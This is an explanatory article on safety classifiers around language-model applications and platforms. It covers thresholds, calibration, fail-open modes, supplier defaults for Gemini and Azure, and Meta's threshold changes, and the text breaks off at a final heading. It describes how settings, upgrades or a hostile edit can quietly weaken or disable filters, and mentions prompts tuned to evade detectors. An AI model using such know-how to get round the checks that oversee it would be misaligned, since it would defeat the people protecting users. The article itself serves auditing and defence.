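# Safety classifiers in applications: how settings weaken them, and how to test and protect those settings

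## What a safety classifier in an application does and which settings govern it

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, images or other content for a kind of harm, such as harassment or the encouragement of self-harm, so that software can allow, block or flag it. Companies that build chat assistants use one to check what the user sends to the language model, and often another to check the model's answer. Forums, games and messaging services use them to check what users send each other. Developers usually call the set of checks around a model its "guardrails". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper presenting one such classifier, describes external safety classifiers as an increasingly standard layer around language models.

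How well the layer protects people depends partly on the classifier and partly on how people set it up. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report growing recognition that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model inside it. A small one-author experiment, *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), kept one language model fixed and varied only the safety instructions and the content filter around it. Adding a simple classifier made attacks noticeably less successful and the system modestly slower.

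### The path of one message

When a pupil asks a school's homework helper about household chemicals, code on the application's server first sends the question to a safety classifier (the input check) and applies a rule to the result. If the rule blocks the question, the pupil gets a stock refusal and the language model never receives the question. The gateway software in API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* likewise rejects a flagged request before it calls the model. If the rule allows the question, the code passes it to the model, usually with the earlier conversation. The model's answer then goes through an output check, and depending on the result, the code may show the answer, replace it, or hold it until a person has read it.

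The input and output checks catch different things, since a harmless question can lead to a dangerous answer. The model can also respond safely to a dangerous question by refusing it, though the refusal may still set off the output check. In *Moderation*, the guide to its text and image classifier, OpenAI warns developers that a safe response can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

Many applications have more safeguards than these. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building them, also describes checks on the documents an application looks up and the tools the model uses, as well as rules that steer the conversation. *Protect* (2025), a paper on guardrails for businesses, adds limits on what a model may do on its own during a multi-step task. A forum where people write to each other needs only one check and code that decides whether a post appears;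 it doesn't need a language model.

The code between the checks can undo a correct verdict. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails toolkit advises developers to add a user's message to the stored conversation only after the message has passed the checks. If the code adds it earlier, a blocked message stays in the history and the model receives it with every later turn. The toolkit can also run a check before the model call or alongside it. Running both at once shortens the user's wait, but the model then receives the message before the check has returned a verdict.

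### Score and decision

A classifier assesses content, and the application controls what happens to that content afterwards. The classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. When a developer asks for scores together with a generated answer, the model writes the answer as usual, however high the scores are.

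The threshold is the score at or above which the application blocks or flags content. The supplier of a ready-made flag has already chosen where "harmful" begins, but the operator, meaning whoever runs the application, can add its own threshold. The guardrail in *openai moderation guardrail*, a guide on Mozilla.ai's documentation site, rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if any category score exceeds the operator's threshold. Because either condition is enough for rejection, the operator can make the check stricter than OpenAI's flag but not looser. If the code ignores the flag and uses only the scores, the operator can also make the check looser.

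IBM's OneShield system uses separate programs to detect risks and to decide what to do about them (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, *OneShield*, 2025). Each detector looks for one kind of risk and has no access to the others' findings. A policy manager collects all the findings and then lets the text pass, blocks it or masks part of it. For example, a policy might allow a person's name or mildly rude language but block a sentence that combines a name with any sign of hate, a decision no single detector could make. On a public software project, IBM used the same kind of detectors to trigger human review instead of masking. They flagged suspicious contributions and held up the automatic merge until a team had looked at them.

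Two measures describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other. Neither means much for a deployed product unless the code acts on what the classifier flags.

### Three ways to connect a classifier

A filter that the model's provider has built into its service takes the least work for an operator. François and colleagues note that most closed models available over the internet come with some such protection. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, for instance, the filter runs on both the prompt and the model's answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that the developer still has to write code to handle the error returned for a blocked prompt and the marker returned with a filtered answer. A built-in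 filter can also give the operator little to measure. François and colleagues point out that some hosted services give developers no probability scores, which rules out some standard ways of calculating accuracy.

A separate moderation service leaves more to the application. The service only returns scores or flags, so developers have to write code that sends it content from every route the content can take and acts on the results. The service works with any company's language model, and with user posts that are never sent to one.

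Operators can also run the classifier on their own machines. They often use a guard model, a classifier built from a language model that judges content against a written policy. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime checks on AI agents, lists the well-known Llama Guard among the dedicated screening models. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) offers both a guard model and the platform around it for private use. François and colleagues see this control as an advantage because no supplier can change the tool unexpectedly. However, the operator must maintain the classifier and keep it fast enough that nobody is tempted to skip it. *Protect* reports delays and reliability problems where businesses chain several checks together.

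Many applications combine these arrangements. For example, a single configuration of NVIDIA's toolkit can call a guard model, an outside moderation service and the operator's own code. Each part has its own settings, and a change to one part's settings may not be reflected in the others.

### The settings

NIST, in its glossary entry *configuration settings*, defines these as the parameters that people can change in hardware, software or firmware and that affect a system's security or function. (NIST is the US standards institute.) For a safety classifier, they come down to the following:

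- The threshold, which may apply to each category separately or to several checks together. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, combines the scores from a group of checks and skips the model call once the result reaches a "stop threshold".
- The on/off switch, and with it the connection to actual traffic. An operator can create a check in API7's gateway and leave it unattached, in which case it inspects nothing.
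- Block or annotate only. In annotate-only mode the classifier reports what it finds but blocks nothing; some products call this "detect" or "inspect only". The mode has good uses. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, runs each new policy on a sample of live traffic this way before the policy can affect users.
- The categories. A classifier may be able to score a dozen kinds of harm while the configuration asks about two of them.
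- What content the application sends: the user's message, the model's answer, or both; the latest turn or the whole conversation; text alone or images too; documents and tool results or neither.
- The time limit and the behaviour on error. To fail open is to let a request through when the classifier gives no verdict. To fail closed is to refuse or hold a request when the classifier gives no verdict.
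- The classifier's version. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference offers both a "latest" name and a dated one. The "latest" name brings improvements without any work, but a threshold that suited the old model may not suit its replacement.
- Who may edit each of the above.

"Fail safe" can have opposite meanings. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses "failing safe" for the secure choice, the opposite of failing open. OpenAI's guardrails toolkit uses "Fail-Safe Mode" for the setting that lets the application carry on when a check breaks. A manager told that the filter "fails safe" could therefore believe the opposite of what the software does. MITRE attributes failing open to a desire to keep a product working and its support costs low, and warns that failing open gives administrators a false sense of security.

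Editing rights come last in the list because they determine who can change all the other settings. Drupal lets site administrators, who need not be programmers, change the settings of its checks. In *Persona Guardrail*, an approved policy goes out as a configuration file, without a new release of the software that runs the classifier. Both designs let people respond quickly to a new kind of abuse, but a change to the protection can miss the review that a code change would get, unless the operator adds one. *Persona Guardrail* adds one by requiring an independent person to approve every activation in production.

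### Configuration-level bypass

A configuration-level bypass occurs when harmful content gets through because of how someone set up or connected the classifier, not because the content fooled it. For example, a forum operator might buy a good classifier and create a rule that blocks threats, but never attach the rule to the private-message feature. If a user then sends another user a threat in plain words, the threat gets through because the message never reaches the classifier, which would have caught it.

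Crafted content can get past a classifier even when the settings are as the operator intended. For example, a forum user might reword a threat until the classifier gives it a low score. The rule is attached and the check runs at the intended threshold, but the verdict is wrong. Researchers have studied this problem a good deal. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that attackers can get past classifier-based guardrails with prompts tuned against the particular detector. Classifiers also miss some harmful content that nobody has disguised, which is ordinary model error.

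An investigator can usually tell these cases apart by running the same content through the same version of the classifier with the settings the operator intended. If the classifier now blocks the content, the configuration was at fault. If the content still passes, the weakness is in the classifier or the intended settings. The repair depends on the cause, since a better-trained classifier would not have helped with the private messages.

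A configuration-level bypass is similar to what security people call a misconfiguration. NIST's *misconfiguration* entry covers incorrect or suboptimal configurations that may lead to vulnerabilities, and one of its definitions distinguishes them from software flaws. A configuration-level bypass is a somewhat broader concept because it can also result from a setting the operator intended.

### Accident, choice and hostile change

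A given threshold value lets through the same content whether it was set by mistake, by company policy or by an attacker. For example, if the threshold for violent content on a writing site has been raised, the filter catches less. An engineer may have accidentally copied a test configuration into the live system, the company may have decided that crime novelists should be able to write murder scenes, or someone with a stolen administrator's password may have raised the threshold to weaken the filter.

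Deliberate changes to a classifier's settings often start from a real nuisance. In *Moderation scores and flags*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the maker of a small text editor describes eagerly adopting moderation after a warning from OpenAI, and suspending accounts after three flagged requests. Harmless requests were flagged far too often. To avoid punishing ordinary customers, the developer stopped using the flags and applied a cut-off to the category scores instead, but this still seemed too strict.

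François and colleagues similarly divide harms from AI systems as a whole into intentional harm, unintentional harm, and "inappropriate deployments", in which people suffer because someone misunderstood what a system really does. The last category fits fairly well when an operator believes that a filter blocks content but it only annotates it. These categories describe the harm, but for a setting it also matters whether the people responsible for the product agreed to the change. An auditor can't tell this from the setting's value, and so needs a record of who made the change, when, and with whose approval. A second reviewer may stop a mistake or a hostile edit by one person. A deliberate choice will normally pass review, and then it matters whether the people who approved it knew how much more harmful content it would let through.

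## How a threshold turns a score into a decision, and what moving it does

For any threshold t, recall, the false-positive rate and a third measure, precision, are simple fractions:

- recall at t = harmful items scoring t or more ÷ all harmful items
- false-positive rate at t = harmless items scoring t or more ÷ all harmless items
- precision at t = harmful items scoring t or more ÷ all items scoring t or more

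Raising t cannot increase recall or the false-positive rate, because anything that clears the higher threshold also clears the lower one. Precision usually rises with t, but it also depends on how much of the content is harmful. The same classifier at the same threshold will have lower precision on a polite school forum than on a forum full of abuse, because the school forum has more harmless posts to flag by mistake for every harmful one.

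### A worked example

Suppose a messaging service carries 1,000,000 messages a day and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are harmful. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The classifier's scores for harmless and harmful messages each follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. The average score is 0 for harmless messages and 2.5 for harmful ones, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups completely.

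A threshold of 1.5 is one standard deviation below the average score for harmful messages. About 84% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the filter catches 4,207 of the 5,000 harmful messages and misses 793. The same threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for harmless messages, so the filter also wrongly blocks 6.7% of them, or about 66,500 out of 995,000.

| Threshold | Harmful messages that pass | Harmless messages blocked | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
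|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 793 | 66,500 | 84% | 6.7% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 2,500 | 6,200 | 50% | 0.62% | 29% |
| 3.5 | 4,207 | 230 | 16% | 0.02% | 77% |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 lets through about 1,700 more harmful messages a day, and raising it again to 3.5 lets through about 1,700 more. The first step spares about 35 harmless messages for each extra harmful one that passes, while the second spares between three and four. An operator who liked the result of the first step could repeat it and spare far fewer harmless messages for the same increase in harmful ones.

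The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose one missed harmful message is k times as bad as one harmless message blocked. The total damage is then lowest at the threshold t at which a message scoring exactly t has odds of 1 to k of being harmful. In this example, 1.5 is the best threshold if k is about 107, and 2.5 is best if k is about 9. For 3.5 to be best, k would have to be about 0.7, which means that blocking a harmless message is worse than delivering a harmful one. Few operators write down a value for k, but every threshold they choose implies one. Even when software searches automatically for a good configuration, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

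### Why complaints push thresholds up

At a threshold of 2.5, the service blocks about 6,200 harmless messages a day. The senders notice, and some write to customer support. The 2,500 harmful messages that get through produce no error. Someone who receives a threat may report it, or may just leave the service. With a chat assistant, the person who receives a dangerous answer has often requested it and has no reason to complain.

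Support staff therefore hear mostly about wrongful blocks, and an engineer who responds to their tickets will tend to raise the threshold. The text-editor developer who gave up on OpenAI's flags was responding to this kind of mistake. If the messaging service raises its threshold from 2.5 to 3.5, wrongful blocks fall by 96% and precision more than doubles, so the change looks like a success, but the number of harmful messages that pass rises from 2,500 to 4,207. Appeals don't reveal this increase, because only people whose content the filter blocked can appeal.

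To see how many harmful messages the classifier misses, someone has to label a large random sample of the messages that passed. About one in 400 passed messages is harmful at a threshold of 2.5, and about one in 240 at 3.5. A sample of 1,000 would contain two or three harmful messages at 2.5 and about four at 3.5, too small a difference to tell the settings apart.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Many classifiers return scores between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities. The scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequency of harm, so that about 80% of the items scoring about 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can rank content well and still be badly calibrated. If a developer halved every score, the content would stay in the same order, but a score of 0.4 would now mean what 0.8 meant before.

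In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the confidence of nine guard models matched their accuracy on twelve public sets of test content. A guard model writes its verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers converted the model's raw scores for the two words into probabilities that add up to one. They then grouped the verdicts by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Researchers typically regard an error above 10% as poor.

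All nine models had average errors above 10%. The lowest averages were WildGuard's 14.4% on users' prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4% on models' answers. Llama Guard 3 had an error of 7.6% on one set of prompts and 33.4% on another, so its scores can't have meant the same thing on both. The usual fault was overconfidence. On one set of prompts, three of the models gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. When scores cluster near 0 and 1 like this, moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes few verdicts, so an operator may think the filter is now more lenient when it has barely changed. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

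Accurate verdicts didn't guarantee reliable confidence scores either. On prompts written to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of the study because their scores don't translate directly into probabilities. An operator who switches suppliers but keeps the threshold at 0.8 therefore probably won't get the same level of protection.

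The chance that a message with a given score is harmful also depends on how common harmful messages are. In the worked example, a message that scores exactly 2.5 has a 10% chance of being harmful, but in a test set where half of the messages are harmful, that chance would be 96%. Developers who calibrated the classifier on that test set would report the score as 0.96. If an operator with the worked example's traffic blocked everything from 0.96 upwards, expecting to catch only near-certain cases, about seven in ten of the blocked messages would be harmless.

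Liu and colleagues also tried two corrections that don't require retraining the model. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted to labelled examples, worked better for models' answers. Contextual calibration worked better for prompts. It corrects for the model's bias towards one verdict when the input has no real content, and it needs no labelled examples. With only two possible verdicts, both corrections leave the order of the scores unchanged, so they don't improve the trade-off between recall and false positives. But they change what each score means, so the operator has to set the threshold again, as when a supplier changes the model.

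### Probability and severity

Even a well-calibrated score may measure only how likely content is to be harmful, when the operator cares about how bad the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence could get the higher probability rating, even though a reader could well think the second describes a worse injury.

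The filter in that guide rates the probability that content is harmful as negligible, low, medium or high, and it blocks on that rating alone. The "Block few" setting blocks only content rated high. If the filter rated the punching sentence high and the slashing sentence medium, it would block the first and allow the second. Raising the threshold allows content rated less likely to be harmful, which isn't necessarily milder. An operator who raises it to allow the cartoon violence in a children's game could therefore also allow severe content.

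Google's cloud platform gives each response a severity score separate from its probability score. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that developers can have the filter use probability alone or block a response if either score reaches the threshold. In one of Google's sample outputs, the filter gave a response a negligible probability (0.11) but a low severity (0.28) for hate speech. If the operator had set the filter to block everything rated low or above in that category, it would pass the response using probability alone but block it using both scores.

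The scores a filter uses also depend on where the developer sets the threshold. The API for current models uses both probability and severity by default, while the web console uses only probability and can't add severity. The same threshold may therefore produce a stricter filter in code than in the console, so a team that tests it in one and uses it in the other may not get the filter it tested.

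### Adjustable sensitivity

*OpenGuardrails*, a guard model and platform released in October 2025, lets an application send a threshold and a list of harm categories with each request. A bank could ask for strict checks on leaked data and a creative-writing site could turn off the political category, both using the same running model. The platform calculates a probability of "unsafe" from the guard model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe", much as Liu and colleagues did.

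The paper argues that fixed labels can't fit every organisation's policy. Its example is Qwen3Guard, a guard model that labels some content "controversial". In strict mode the model treats this content as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. On ToxicChat, a standard test set, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Neither mode suited both sets because the people who labelled them had different standards for what counts as unsafe, as companies do in their policies.

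These figures are good evidence against a single fixed threshold, but weaker evidence that an adjustable one is the remedy. *OpenGuardrails* reports average F1 scores of 87.1 on English prompts and 88.5 on English answers, higher than the other guard models it compares, but no results at different thresholds. On ToxicChat and Aegis individually, it scored 79.1 and 82.0, below the better-suited Qwen3Guard mode on each dataset. A threshold also changes only how high a score must be before the classifier flags a text, so if one charity regards advice on safer drug use as harmful and another provides it, they need different policies.

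The names of the levels can also mislead. The paper sets "low" at a threshold of 0.3, "medium" at 0.5 and "high" at 0.7, so "high" blocks the least. Elsewhere it describes high sensitivity as acting on less confident signs of harm, which would require a low threshold. An administrator who selects "high" needs to know whether the word refers to the threshold or to the sensitivity.

### October 2023: Meta lowers its thresholds

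Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has made threshold changes that affected enormous numbers of people. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal story *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* that managers made the automatic filters stricter and, when the comments kept coming, made them stricter again for the Palestinian territories alone.

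US Senator Elizabeth Warren set out the newspaper's figures in a letter to Meta that December. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful when its systems were at least 80% certain that it broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* also reports the cut from 80% to 40% and a five- to tenfold increase in comments.

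The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, later obtained confirmation of the general change. According to its December 2023 decision *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, Meta had lowered the thresholds of its hate speech, incitement and bullying classifiers for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The decision gives no percentages, so the 80, 40 and 25 come from the newspaper's reporting. The Board explained that the lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts when human reviewers were short of time, but more likely to remove harmless posts about the war by mistake. The change was meant to be temporary, but Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

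If Meta's scores were calibrated, three out of four comments scoring exactly 25% would have been within the rules. The share among all the hidden comments would be lower, because many of them scored higher. But the scores may well not have been calibrated, since the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic. If the classifier gave hostile comments in that dialect unusually low scores, the lower threshold could have only raised recall to the level elsewhere. If it mistook ordinary speech for abuse, the lower threshold would have hidden many innocent comments. Members of an internal forum for Muslim employees objected that Meta was contradicting its public promise to apply its rules equally. Equal thresholds wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, so Meta would have to compare error rates across languages and dialects to check for it.

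Meta wrongly removed a post about Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both times on a classifier score and without human review. The Oversight Board, which reviewed the case, thought that the lowered threshold for violent and graphic content may have contributed to the removal. Users have little protection from a classifier's mistakes if a classifier also decides their appeals.

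### January 2025: Meta raises them

Fifteen months later Meta did the opposite and raised the thresholds of its automated systems. In December 2024 it had been removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the higher thresholds among several changes made after January. The company also required several layers of review in some cases, turned off systems that made too many mistakes, and relied more on users to report less serious violations. Meta says that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the fall at more than 75%.

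Removals also fell between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Removals for hateful conduct dropped from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and action against bullying and harassment dropped from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. Part of the fall in mistakes therefore probably came from removing less, since a company that halves its removals at the same accuracy also halves its wrongful removals.

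For the harmful content that got through, the best public measure is what Meta calls prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people see breaks its rules. In the first quarter of 2025, prevalence stayed much the same for most kinds of harm. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose more, and Meta's explanations for it have changed from report to report:

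| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new thresholds) |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | increased again | the changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new training and procedures for the people who label the samples |
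| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Higher thresholds can't explain all of the rise from 0.06% to 0.20%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes much of that quarter's increase to the new labelling, so the figures before and after it aren't comparable. The best evidence is from the second quarter, before the labelling changed, when Meta blamed the increase on its efforts to make fewer mistakes and said it had taken steps to limit the damage. But the thresholds were only one of several changes in that quarter too.

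Since the third quarter of 2025, Meta has also published its precision, which was initially above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in the first half of 2026. Meta presents precision as a way to hold itself accountable for wrongful removals. It serves that purpose, but it doesn't measure how much harm the company misses. In the worked example, the same threshold change that raises precision from 29% to 77% cuts recall from 50% to 16%.

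Settings and faults can also change the numbers without a policy decision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a brief period in late 2025.

In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (April 2025), the Oversight Board criticized Meta's January changes as "announced hastily", with no public information about any earlier study of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automatic detection would harm some parts of the world more than others.

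### The case for each direction

The argument for lower thresholds is that harmful content hurts people who never agreed to the risk. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* compares the number of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after Meta's 2025 change. Targeted hate rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. Some comments called for lawmakers to be murdered. The report attributes the increases to Meta's decision to scale back automatic enforcement. That is plausible, but these are raw counts, which a busier or angrier political year would also have increased.

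The argument for higher thresholds is that wrongful removals also cause harm, sometimes serious harm. A person in a war zone may lose the means to tell others what is happening. The hostage case is an Israeli example of this harm, though it involved a rule rather than a threshold. Meta's strict ban on videos of the kidnappings also removed posts by people trying to draw attention to the hostages. The Board thought Meta should have relaxed the ban sooner.

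An operator can set a different threshold for each category. The k in the worked example can be large for threats to children and small for swearing. When Meta relaxed its automatic enforcement, it kept it for the most severe violations, and it continued to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report. An operator can also make the penalty lighter, since mistakenly removing one comment is easier to justify than mistakenly suspending an account. When Meta automatically removed copies of banned videos from the October 2023 attack, it withheld the "strikes" that can lead to a suspension, and the Oversight Board found that this kind of leniency can make a strict rule more proportionate.

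A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and catch 10% more violations. Some of its employees dispute the benefit and warn that the systems remove legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. An average over all languages could hide that problem, and so can a single threshold.

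## Defaults and switches that turn a classifier off

Switching a filter off removes the protection that raising its threshold would only reduce. If the messaging service in the worked example switched off its filter instead of running it at a threshold of 2.5, 5,000 harmful messages a day would get through instead of 2,500. The 6,200 wrongful blocks would also stop, as would the complaints about them. An operator's filter can be off even if the operator never switched it off, because the supplier decides what a filter does when the developer sets nothing, and can change that default.

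### What two large suppliers do by default

Google turns off the adjustable filters for its current Gemini models by default, but developers can turn them on. Microsoft turns its filters on by default, and for OpenAI's models, it lets only approved customers turn the main ones off.

The main filter on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, rates the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, it blocks medium- and high-severity content by default, in both prompts and answers. Any customer can make it stricter or relax it to block only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn it off or set it to annotate-only. Only "managed customers" can apply, and in December 2025 Microsoft was not adding any more of them. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the same default and a similar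 approval rule in October 2024.

Microsoft is less strict about some other models in its catalogue. Its *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* covers "serverless" deployments, where a customer uses a model without managing the machines it runs on. The customer can turn off the filter in these deployments with a toggle. The filter also doesn't run if the developer calls the model through an API other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, unless they add filtering separately.

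| Service and date of documentation | If the developer sets nothing | What the developer can turn off | Approval | What stays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, Gemini 2.5 and later (October 2026) | Adjustable filters are off | All five adjustable categories | Not needed | Protection against core harms, such as content that endangers children |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, 2.5 Flash and later (July 2026) | Adjustable filters are off | All four adjustable categories | Not needed for OFF; Google restricts BLOCK_NONE | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data |
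| Azure OpenAI, four harm categories (December 2025) | Blocks medium and high severity | All four categories | Needed | Without approval, blocking of high-severity content |
| Azure OpenAI, jailbreak detection (December 2025) | On | The whole check | Not needed | The harm filters above |
| Serverless models on Azure (June 2026) | Blocks from medium severity for text models and from low for image models | The whole filter, separately for each deployment | None mentioned | None mentioned |

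By default, Azure OpenAI checks users' prompts for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules) but doesn't check documents for hidden malicious instructions. A developer who has heard that Azure's filters are on by default could easily assume that the document check is on too.

The names of the levels can also mislead someone who changes them. "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards and "High" flags only the most severe content, but in its June 2026 overview Microsoft calls "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive. An administrator who relied on that description and chose "High" for a children's service would get the weakest setting other than off. The same confusion arises in *OpenGuardrails*, where "high" could mean a high threshold or high sensitivity.

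### How the Gemini default changed

In July 2024, Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm in any of the four adjustable categories unless the developer chose otherwise. It described this default as suitable for most uses.

The default began to change on 24 September 2024, when Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced two new versions of Gemini 1.5 in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*. Google would not apply the filters by default to these versions, which had the suffix "-002". Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick said this would let developers choose the configuration that best suited their use. In the same announcement, Google offered faster answers and cut the price of 1.5 Pro by more than half, so a developer might well have upgraded without thinking about safety settings.

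By November 2025, Google said the default safety setting was "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some", the old medium setting, for the rest. It didn't say which models counted as newer. In October 2026, Google said the default was "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later.

Google now attributes the default to the model's "inherent safety" and says that the model's normal behaviour covers most uses. This argument is partly reasonable, because a filter has less to catch if the model refuses to write a threat, and the filter still makes mistakes on harmless text. But Google's guide gives no figures for how much harmful content the filters catch beyond what the model refuses. In its Google Cloud guide, Google also warns that Gemini models can generate harmful responses, especially when a user explicitly asks for them.

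A model that produces safer output also can't replace a filter that a developer was using to judge other people's writing. Google's July 2024 guide suggested building a toxicity classifier from the safety settings. If a forum had done that and relied on the default thresholds, a new model's safer output would not have helped the forum detect abusive posts.

Developers can't turn off the core protections. Google's guide for mobile and web developers, *Understand and configure safety settings*, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover. Ordinary bullying falls under the adjustable harassment category, so developers whose applications need protection against it have to turn that filter on.

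### Losing the filter through an upgrade

Suppose the developer built the school's homework helper on Gemini 1.5 Pro in July 2024. They tried some hostile prompts, saw the filter block them, and wrote no safety settings into the code. They set the code to use the "latest" version of the model.

Willison (2024) noted in *Updated production-ready Gemini models* that Google planned in September to move its "latest" names to the new models within days. After the move, the homework helper's code would have called a model with no adjustable filter, though nobody at the school had edited anything. A developer who had specified the older version by its "-001" suffix would have kept the filter for the time being.

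Specifying a version only postpones the problem, because suppliers retire old models. Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June 2026 and recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite, both of which have the filters off by default. In October 2026 it began automatically routing requests for 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash to newer models. Those redirections didn't change the filter default, but a future redirection could send an application's requests to a model with a different default.

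A developer who sets thresholds for only some categories leaves the adjustable filters off for the rest. Google's current sample code sets a strict threshold for hate speech and nothing else, so a developer who copies it gets no adjustable filter for harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content or jailbreaks. In July 2024, the same omission would have left the other categories at the medium threshold.

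Even if a developer sets every threshold explicitly, filtering may change after a model upgrade. In a post on Google's cloud forum, *Safety Settings not being applied correctly when using the gemini-1.5-pro-002 model*, the user ChrisMICDUP described sending a message with obscenities and a threat to kill to an older and a newer version of the model, with all thresholds set to "block only high". The older version rated the message high for harassment and dangerous content and blocked it, while the newer one rated it low or negligible in every category. In later tests, the developer chose the strictest threshold, but comments that seemed unsafe still passed.

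This report comes from one developer, who got inconsistent results from different messages, so we can't tell from it how much weaker the new filter was. But Google ties each filter to a model version, leaving it unchanged after the model's release and possibly changing it for the next model. An application that sets explicit thresholds is therefore protected if the defaults change, but can still be affected by a change to the classifier.

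A developer who looks up the default may also find an outdated answer. Google's cloud guide gives OFF as the default for recent models but labels medium as the default in a sample request further down. Google's *Understand and use safety settings*, another guide for app developers, still gave the old medium default in 2026. The November 2025 guide contained both the old default and the new one. A developer who writes a threshold for every category into the code at least doesn't have to work out which statement is current.

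### Why OFF differs from BLOCK_NONE

Neither OFF nor BLOCK_NONE blocks anything in the adjustable categories. Google still calculates the ratings and returns them with the model's answer under BLOCK_NONE, but it returns no ratings under OFF.

Suppose the homework helper gives 100,000 answers a day, and the filter would rate 50 of them medium or high. With the old default, the logs show 50 blocked answers. With BLOCK_NONE, they show no blocked answers but 50 ratings of medium or high, so staff can read those answers and decide whether the filter should block them. With OFF, the logs show neither blocks nor ratings. Someone who looks only at the number of blocks could think that pupils had stopped asking for harmful content.

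OFF also makes problems harder to investigate later. If a parent complains in June about a change made in March, the school has no ratings from the months in between. It could run the old answers through a classifier at that point, but only if it kept them, and it may have good privacy reasons not to.

The change in Google's documented default from "Block none" to "Off" may therefore have mattered, even though both settings let everything through. If the descriptions were accurate at the time, applications that relied on the default stopped receiving ratings.

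Developers can't always choose the more informative setting. Google Cloud lets only some customers use BLOCK_NONE with stable models, while OFF is available to everyone and is the default. The October 2026 guide to the Gemini API doesn't list BLOCK_NONE among its thresholds. Google Cloud customers without access to BLOCK_NONE can choose "block only high", which blocks content rated high and still returns ratings.

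### Filters that are present but inactive

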